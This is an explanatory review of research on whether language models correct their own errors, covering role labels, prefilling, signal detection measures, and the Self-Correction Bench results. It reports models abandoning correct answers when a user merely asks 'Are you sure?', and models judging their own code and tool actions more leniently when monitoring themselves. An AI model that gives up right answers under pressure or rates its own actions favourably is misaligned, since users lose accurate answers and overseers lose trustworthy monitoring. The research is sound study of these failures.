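# Self-correction blind spots in language models judging their own outputs

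## How a model comes to read its own output

Language models sometimes fail to correct a mistake in their own output that they would reject if someone else presented it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example, in which the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the supplied answer is "The answer is 3." When Tsui placed that answer in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it, but when he placed the same words in the user's message, right after the question, the model replied that the answer was 2.

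So the model can evidently add. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot. He measures it as the share of a model's success at correcting errors in the user's turn that is lost when the same errors appear in the model's own turn. Understanding how the same words can be treated so differently requires knowing what a model receives as input and how software marks who said what.

### Tokens, context and role labels

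A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of them, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps. Chat models also just "continue a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models.

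Once a token has joined the sequence, the model processes it the same way it processes the user's question. The software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire sequence for each new one, as Oakland University's *KV-Cache* explains. Storing these results adds no record of who wrote each token. *notes on transformer consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that no part of the network can distinguish a prompt from the model's own fresh output.

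A model's context window contains all the text it can draw on while it writes, including the reply in progress. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds up to a million tokens in recent Claude models, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that keeps no memory between requests by default, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation each time. The earlier replies in that conversation need not have come from Claude.

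The sequence therefore needs marks to show where one speaker stops and another begins. A chat template turns a list of messages into a single run of tokens, with special control tokens around each message. Every message has a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four: system for standing instructions, user for input from outside, assistant for what the model has already written, and tool for results from software the model has called. The marks can differ even between chat models built on the same underlying model. In Hugging Face's guide, one such model brackets the user's messages, while another puts a speaker label before every message. Using the wrong marks drastically reduces performance. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

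Models learn what these labels mean during post-training. Pretraining comes first and produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training covers everything after that, starting with fine-tuning on example conversations and usually continuing with training toward replies that people prefer or that an automatic check confirms. A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, often in a separate field. Newer Claude models keep that reasoning in the context in later turns and older ones drop it, so a model reviewing its earlier answer may not have the reasoning behind that answer.

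The assistant's turn is only text with a label, so an experimenter can write part of it as if the model had written it and let the model continue. This is called prefilling. In a harmless example from Anthropic's guide to its interface, the reply to a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant already begins "The answer is (", and the model adds the letter C. Tsui's sum is prefilled the same way, but with a complete false sentence. Some models don't accept prefilled text. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and Tsui found that most closed-source models offered no way to prefill. Experiments with prefilling therefore rely mainly on models with public weights, which researchers can run themselves with control over every token.

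### What else marks text as the model's own

A model's own text can differ from other text in its wording as well as its label. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct process answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers, and lower still when those answers appeared in the assistant's turn. Each of five models showed the same pattern with its own text. The base version of the Llama model did not, and neither did post-trained models of around two billion parameters, so the effect seems to need both post-training and size.

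The same model could also report, when asked, that the opening of its reply had been inserted. G. and Lindsey traced this ability to a comparison between the reply's content and a plan for it that the model had formed while processing the user's question. In one test, they prompted the model to think of a food and started its reply with haggis. When they then replaced the stored results for the question with those from a prompt that did ask about haggis, the model stopped reporting an insertion. The model doesn't need to remember writing anything to do this, since it computes the plan from the question and would compute it again given the same question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise reports some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text input.

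Prefilled text is an imperfect stand-in for text the model wrote, which matters for the experiments in later sections. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 directly whether someone had inserted its earlier words. It flagged between 9% and 35% of insertions that went against its usual preferences, depending on the method of insertion, and never flagged text it had written itself.

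### Whose error, and when the model reviews it

An injected error is one that the experimenter wrote or chose and inserted into the conversation. An own error is one that the tested model generated itself. Researchers also call these off-policy and on-policy errors, where "policy" means the model's own way of producing text. A real mistake by another language model also counts as injected if an experimenter puts it in the tested model's turn.

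With injected errors, an experimenter can put exactly the same mistake in two places and choose mistakes so simple that the model must be able to fix them. But injected errors cannot be used to estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. That requires studying errors the models make themselves, which introduces a selection effect, because a model is more likely to make a mistake where its knowledge is weak and is therefore also less likely to be able to correct it.

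When the review happens also matters. A model can correct itself unprompted while it is still writing an answer. Tsui's sum tests this, since the model could continue after "The answer is 3" and retract it. In a later turn, the user asks the model to check or rate its finished reply, which still appears in the assistant's turn. In a fresh context, the model reviews the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. The work then usually appears in the user's message, as a document by someone else would.

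In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared such arrangements for models that monitor their own code and tool use. They kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They also distinguished between stating in the prompt that the model wrote something and implying it through the structure of the conversation. For reasoning models, they did not prefill an action and ask for a rating within the same reply, partly because the interfaces don't allow it and partly because the model's reasoning about the action would not match its reasoning about the rating.

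When a model reviews its output in a fresh context instead of in a later turn of the same conversation, the role label changes, the earlier turns disappear, and the request for review is often worded differently. If the model judges its work more harshly in the fresh context, that comparison alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Why an uncorrected error is ambiguous

A model that writes a wrong answer and moves on may lack the knowledge to recognize the mistake, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but Tsui points out that missing knowledge calls for a more capable model, while unused knowledge calls for different post-training or a different prompt.

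If the model corrects the same error when it is placed in the user's turn, it had the ability to correct it. If it fails there too, it may lack the knowledge or may simply need a different prompt. This doubt about its ability is serious for a faulty step in a long proof, but not for 1 + 1. Even a successful correction in the user's turn only shows what the model can do with that input, not that it detected the error while writing its own answer.

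There is a further snag. A model that objects to a wrong answer from the user might object to a right one as well.

### Catching more errors by rejecting more

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for yes-or-no judgments, addresses this problem by measuring two parts of a judge's performance separately. Sensitivity is how well the judge separates wrong answers from right ones, and response bias is how readily the judge says "wrong". Calling a correct answer wrong is a false rejection.

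Take 100 answers, 50 of them wrong and 50 right, and three invented judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 70 |
| Strict | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 70 |
| Discerning | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90 |

The strict judge catches 45 errors, compared with 25 for the lenient one, but it also rejects 20 more right answers, so it gives no more correct verdicts overall. Only the discerning judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

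The usual formulas make this exact. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and F the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Then

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias, or criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The lenient and the strict judge both have a sensitivity of 1.28. Their criteria are +0.64 and −0.64 respectively, where a positive number means the judge is reluctant to reject. The discerning judge has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of zero.

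Real models differ in the same way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at a test of whether models call a software tool when they should. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but the Gemma model rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it was of no use.

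A model that checks work can reject good work or accept bad work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write programs to check the work of AI agents, some programs rejected everything they received, so they caught every error but were useless as checks. These programs accounted for between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the opposite tendency in models that checked answers to questions about medical images. These models mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, so the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer under review was wrong.

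Changing the prompt also easily shifts response bias. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were AI-written, and told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. The higher figure moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure they were given. Across all 72, the criterion shifted by 1.19 on average, while sensitivity changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction.

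A role label could affect a model the same way as that stated percentage. Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's might improve the model's ability to tell right from wrong, or it might only make the model more likely to object. Tsui's scoring gives some protection, because a correction counts only if the model reaches the right final answer. If the model only has to accept or reject an answer, the experiment also needs to place correct answers in both turns and count how many the model rejects.

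## What happens when a model is asked to check its own answer

Most research on self-correction uses a simpler experiment than Tsui's. A model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again, and the researchers compare its accuracy before and after. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback, tool results or hint that its answer is wrong.

When a model checks its own answer, the process can involve four steps: it answers, detects that something is wrong, locates the mistake and revises. Some experiments prompt for these steps separately, while others just ask for a second answer. A model can also correct a wrong answer without noticing the mistake, by solving the problem again from scratch. It may also wrongly identify a mistake in a correct answer and change the answer, so a review can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

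### Counting gains and losses

Questions whose answers stay right or stay wrong make no difference to the comparison, so

accuracy after − accuracy before = share turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

where both shares are percentages of all questions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report these shares for five models. In one of their tests, SAT, the model gets a logical formula made of many clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Another, BBEH, is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and the rows below cover its multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages, rounded to one decimal.

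| Test | Model | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| SAT | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| BBEH | Mistral Large | 27.8 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 26.5 |
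| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| BBEH | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 42.8 |
| BBEH | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 47.8 |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

Claude Haiku's accuracy on BBEH hardly changed after the review, which made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Together, these changes affected 26% of its answers. The review corrected nearly as many answers on BBEH as on SAT, where it made no right answers wrong.

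Stav and colleagues report that the review removed 65.66% of SAT errors, averaged across models. Mistral Large removed 46% of its errors. Gemini 3 Pro removed all of its errors, though only 3% of its answers had been wrong. Pooling the errors of all five models gives a removal rate of about 57%.

A second version of the sum shows when a review is worthwhile. Let a be the starting accuracy, f the fraction of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the fraction of right answers that it spoils. Then

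change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

and accuracy rises only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 50% gains as long as it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 90%, it has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its rate of fixing must be more than nine times its rate of spoiling.

### Early successes that relied on the correct answer

In 2023, two self-correction methods, RCI and Reflexion, seemed to produce large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to the use of correct answers to decide when to stop. In the original experiments, software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop once they matched. The model never reviewed a right answer, so it could not change one to a wrong answer, and s was zero by design.

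Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without that signal. The model answered, wrote feedback on its answer and used the feedback to answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). GPT-4 answered 200 of each.

| Model and test | First answer (%) | After review, stopping at the correct answer (%) | After two reviews without that signal (%) |
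|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the signal, accuracy fell in every case where it had risen before. GPT-3.5's largest drop was on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model toward one of them. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round when prompted to report serious problems, but only to 91.0%, a difference of one question, when prompted to verify its answer and explain.

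Other apparent gains came from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task asked the model to write text containing given words. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the more informative instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

Reviews also require extra calls to the model, which could instead be used for self-consistency, a method that takes the most common answer among several independent attempts. Self-consistency raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5% with three attempts and to 88.2% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised each other's answers also used nine responses and reached 83.0%.

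In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field and found no earlier work in which a model reliably improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback it had written itself. They also identified flaws in earlier experiments. On one test, Reflexion's feedback was whether the answer exactly matched the correct one. Self-Refine's initial prompts sometimes contained mislabeled examples. Researchers studying the removal of harmful content often hadn't told the model to avoid such content in the first place.

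Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. A model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, it only has to do the arithmetic to check an answer. They also accepted that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data.

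### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that change places, and recorded the first wrong step in each. For four of the five kinds, human annotators without special expertise marked the errors, and they agreed almost perfectly.

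GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the exact step where the mistake occurred, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.87% of cases. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.65% on its own solutions. When a model checked each step separately instead of judging the whole solution at once, it flagged more mistakes in solutions that had none, probably because every extra check was another chance of a false alarm.

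For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues cut each solution off just before the first wrong step. PaLM 2 generated that step again, with up to eight attempts to produce a different one, and then finished the solution. On the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers. Cutting the solution at a random step corrected 20.4%, so nearly half of the improvement could have come from trying again. PaLM 2's input didn't include the step it was replacing, so the repair didn't require it to work out what was wrong with that step.

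Even with the true location of the mistake, the procedure turned 3 of the 45 right answers on these puzzles (6.7%) wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

Models still have difficulty locating mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' maths solutions, even when they could consult the correct solution.

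### Where a second look helps

Later results are more favourable, though they depend heavily on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests 11 self-correction methods on maths, commonsense reasoning and programming. One method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write questions about its answer, answer them independently and then revise. It raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 92.2%, while Reflexion, run without the outside tools it normally uses, lowered it to 67.6%.

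With Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers on three hard tests and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. By the formula above, a review with those rates would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 84%.

The largest gains in CorrectBench are doubtful. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, doubled from 18.6% to 37.4% with Chain-of-Verification. But guessing among the four options would score 25%, so something other than lack of knowledge, perhaps the answer format, probably lowered the first score. Tie and colleagues also used only about 100 questions per test and gave no error bars for their main results. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, gained very little. They suggest it already does much of the checking while writing its first answer.

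To see which tasks benefit, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the 23 sub-tasks of BBEH for how much reasoning they take and how easy their answers are to check. Gains were larger on sub-tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those that took more reasoning (0.54). Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on a logic task called Web of Lies. It fell by 4.3 points on movie recommendations and by 2.5 on questions about sport, which both scored low for ease of checking. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on Zebra Puzzles, which scored below the middle of the scale for ease of checking.

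With results pooled across models, the review produced a statistically significant gain on every benchmark Stav and colleagues tried, including three word games. They made sure the review prompts added no correct answers or new constraints. On SAT, however, the second prompt, unlike the first, explained how to check the formula clause by clause. They also didn't compare the review with a majority vote that used the same number of calls. A better first prompt or a second independent attempt might therefore have produced some of the SAT gain.

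### Prompts that change how readily a model revises

The results of a review also depend on how strongly the prompt encourages the model to change its answer. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often 11 models kept a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one. Most models were much better at keeping right answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B kept 99.9% of its right answers but corrected only 7.5% of its wrong ones.

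Yang and colleagues then gave Llama-3-8B three review prompts. One repeated the question, one encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one encouraged the model to look for errors. In their results on yes-or-no questions, the two rates give the sensitivity and criterion defined in the previous section, because changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Llama-3-8B started at 62.3% accuracy, and the last three columns are calculated from that figure and the two rates.

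| Prompt | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Sensitivity | Criterion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | 0.42 | +1.55 | 63.2% |
| Repeats the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | 0.55 | +0.81 | 64.8% |
| Encourages criticism | 45.4% | 62.3% | 0.43 | −0.10 | 57.5% |

With the critical prompt, the model corrected seven times as many wrong answers as with the confident prompt, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three. Sensitivity was low with all three prompts and changed little between them. The prompts mostly affected how likely the model was to change any answer, right or wrong. Yang and colleagues think such differences between prompts may partly explain why earlier papers disagreed about self-correction. Neither prompts nor worked examples reliably improved both the rate of keeping right answers and the rate of correcting wrong ones,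 but fine-tuning did.

### Giving up a right answer

A model that revises too readily may abandon a right answer as soon as the user questions it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five lines. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

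All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because it had started at 88.4% and had far more right answers than wrong ones. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second prompt suggests that the answer is wrong, so it goes beyond intrinsic self-correction.

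Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, followed yes-or-no questions with a more neutral prompt, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama-3.1-8B overturned 58.8% of its right answers, and its accuracy dropped from 69.6% to 49.2%, about chance level. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, overturned 13.2% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 78.7%. If all its replies were a yes or a no, these figures imply that it also overturned about 37% of its wrong answers. That is nearly three times the rate for right answers, but o1-preview started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it needed a rate more than five times as high to avoid losing accuracy.

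A model may respond to a neutral question about its answer much as it does to being told the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer over the wrong one, and found closely similar patterns after "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." Losses were larger on tasks that required a long series of actions in a simulated environment, where GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2% after it reviewed its work.

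Newer models still lose correct answers when they review their work. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro initially answered 34.2% of a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions correctly. On review, it got more than a quarter of those questions wrong, but it corrected slightly more answers than it lost. Some of the answers it lost may have been lucky guesses. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models changed between 38% and 85% of their clues, and their scores rose.

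### Whether stronger models make errors that are harder to fix

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to correct. Li (2026) reports this pattern in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* and calls it the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and corrected 5 of them (16.7%), while GPT-3.5 made 168 and corrected 45 (26.8%).

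Three more corrections by DeepSeek would have eliminated the difference between it and GPT-3.5. Li's 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap, running from 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5.

Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. However, the models classified their own errors, and no human checked the labels. DeepSeek's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30 errors, so the labels probably cover only some of them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models explain their mistakes, nevertheless repeats the explanation as a finding.

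Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that the paradox is not a general rule. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than GPT-3.5 (23.9% against 33.8%), and the larger Qwen2.5 model corrected a smaller share than the smaller one. But the larger Llama-3 model corrected a slightly larger share than the smaller one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% and GPT-3.5 only 20.5%. The mistakes a strong model still makes are plausibly hard ones, but testing this would require giving different models errors of matched difficulty.

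Li also found that a model can correct more errors than it detects. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10.1% of its wrong solutions incorrect but corrected 29.1%, presumably reaching many of the right answers by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 called 81.5% of its wrong solutions incorrect. Li tested only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's high detection rate might just reflect a habit of saying "incorrect", and the results don't show how many right answers a review would change to wrong ones.

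In Li's experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude made fewer corrections when given a hint about where the mistake was. This seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues, but they supplied the true location, whereas Li's hints came from the models themselves and could be wrong.

### What can replace "models cannot self-correct"

"Models cannot self-correct" is too strong as a general claim about models in 2026. All five models in Stav and colleagues' study corrected many of their SAT errors and spoiled almost no correct answers, without being told which answers were wrong. A review helps when a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones well enough for its starting accuracy. The review is most likely to help when checking is easier than solving and the first attempt leaves plenty of errors. It is least likely to help when nothing in the question settles whether an answer is right, or when the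 prompt implies that there must be a mistake. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which could fix and spoil answers at quite different rates.

These experiments also can't establish a self-correction blind spot, because none of them presented the same answer both as the model's own and as someone else's. A model that failed to correct its own mistake might have missed the same mistake in someone else's answer. The experiments also differed in how they labeled the answer. Some of Huang and colleagues' prompts called it "your previous answer", while Stav and colleagues pasted it into a new prompt under the heading "PROPOSED SOLUTION". Li used "this solution" to test detection and "your previous solution" to test correction, so the wording could explain part of the difference between those two results.

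## The same error in the user's turn and in the model's own

Tsui built a benchmark, Self-Correction Bench, to compare the same error in the model's turn and in the user's, a comparison missing from those review experiments.

### One mistake in two places

Each item has a question and a faulty answer or piece of working. In the internal condition, the faulty text is in the assistant's turn, and the model continues from the last word. In the external condition, the same text follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. Tsui gave no instruction to check anything in either condition, so that the two inputs would differ as little as possible.

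One of the harder items asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together. The supplied working counts 60 orders for each of the two larger parties instead of 120, so it gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800. In the external condition, the user's message contains the question followed by this working, still in the first person, so it reads like a student thinking aloud.

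The benchmark has three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Questions | Where the errors come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") | 286 | Trivial tasks that need no reasoning | A simple change to the answer, such as a number that is off by one |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Grade-school maths | GPT-4.1 put one mistake into a correct solution |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Harder maths | Real mistakes in solutions by another language model |

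For GSM8K-SC, Tsui told GPT-4.1 what kind of mistake to make and in which step. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then followed the faulty working to confirm that it led to a wrong answer. The mistakes in PRM800K-SC are genuine, but the tested models didn't make them, so all 2,047 errors count as injected.

He tested 14 open-weight models, half of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, that either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. He allowed 1,024 tokens per response and set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable next token. At a temperature of 0.6, where the software sometimes picks less probable tokens, no model's accuracy on errors in its own turn changed by more than eight percentage points on any dataset.

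Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses against the correct answers. On a sample of 238, its grades matched those of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 95% of cases. Tsui also read 100 responses from each dataset himself. A response counts as correct if it ends with the right answer, whether or not it acknowledges a mistake.

### The formula and what a ratio hides

The blind spot compares the two accuracies:

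blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

In one of Tsui's results, these accuracies are 0.363 for errors in the model's own turn and 0.556 for errors in the user's turn. The first is 65.3% of the second, so the blind spot is 0.347, or 34.7%. A value of 0 means that the position of the error made no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model corrected nothing in its own turn. The value is negative if a model does better with errors in its own turn. If a model corrects nothing in the user's turn either, the formula would divide by zero, so the blind spot is defined as 0.

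A ratio doesn't show how many errors are involved. The following figures are for eight of the models on PRM800K-SC. All are percentages except the difference, which is in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy, error in user's turn | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Difference | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 31 |
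| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 45.5 | 25.5 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.6 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 45.8 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6 | 14.1 | 43.5 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 67.1 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 89 |
| Mistral Small | 49.6 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 97 |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same blind spot, 89%, but Qwen3-32B loses many more answers. It solved about 338 of the 448 items when the error was in the user's turn and 37 when it was in its own, a loss of roughly 300. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 81 to 9, a loss of about 72. It failed most items in both positions, so lack of ability is its larger problem. Its percentage is also based on so few correct answers that nine more in its own turn would have lowered it from 89% to 78%.

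A model with a small blind spot can still leave many errors uncorrected. Llama-3.3-70B has the smallest blind spot in the table, but it corrected fewer errors in its own turn than Qwen3-235B, whose blind spot is much larger. The Llama model scores well on the ratio partly because it also did poorly at correcting errors in the user's turn.

### Results across models and tasks

The blind spot averages 64.5% across the 14 models. Tsui's average accuracies show how it varies with the kind of error:

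| Dataset | Accuracy, error in user's turn (%) | Accuracy, error in model's turn (%) | Blind spot calculated from these averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 45 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 68 |

The models split sharply on SCLI5. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, so its blind spot there can't exceed 2.4%. Llama 4 Maverick corrected 94.8% and Qwen2.5-72B 92.0%, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each corrected only 0.4%, or about one item in 286. Few individual models are therefore close to the average on these easy questions.

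Good performance on SCLI5 also doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, as Qwen2.5-72B lost three quarters of its success on PRM800K-SC. Tsui did find moderate positive correlations between the datasets, which he takes as evidence of a general failure to use knowledge the models have. That evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from 14 models, half of them from one family. The direct comparison of the same items in both positions is better evidence, and it shows a large loss on all three datasets.

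Model size doesn't explain the differences in any simple way. On PRM800K-SC, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters have almost the same blind spot. When Tsui raised the output limit to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's blind spot grew from 39% to 46%, because its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8% with the error in the user's turn but only from 47.5% to 50.9% with the error in its own.

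The first version, from July 2025, already included the 64.5% average but covered only arithmetic and maths. The latest version, from 2026, adds logical deduction and object tracking, using Tyen and colleagues' collection of PaLM 2's mistakes. The blind spot on these two tasks averages 62.8%. The latest version also adds two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, with 41.4%. Other additions are a test on errors that models made themselves and experiments on the causes of the blind spot.

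None of these figures describes the leading models of late 2026. Tsui found small or negative blind spots in reasoning models, so readers shouldn't apply the average to them. Outside researchers also can't reproduce the internal condition on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, because these models reject prefilled text.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) found a related pattern in tool use. It introduced ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 dialogues in which a model uses software tools and either the user or the assistant makes errors. The 12 models reliably identified the user's errors but had trouble with the assistant's. They also did much worse at detecting and repairing their own earlier mistakes than at diagnosing errors in other parties' dialogues. The first comparison differs from Tsui's experiment because a user who gives wrong information makes a different mistake from an assistant that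 calls the wrong tool, and the second may be harder to spot. The second comparison is closer to his, but repairing a mistake also takes more than diagnosing one.

### Errors the models made themselves

To test whether the gap extends beyond injected errors, Tsui collected mistakes in mathematical reasoning and factual answers that models had made and left uncorrected. He then gave each mistake back to the model that had made it, this time in the user's turn. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes.

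That rate is far lower than for injected errors. When an injected error was in the user's turn, the models reached the right answer in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ, but one would expect this contrast from the selection effect in the models' own errors, since moving a mistake to another turn doesn't supply missing knowledge.

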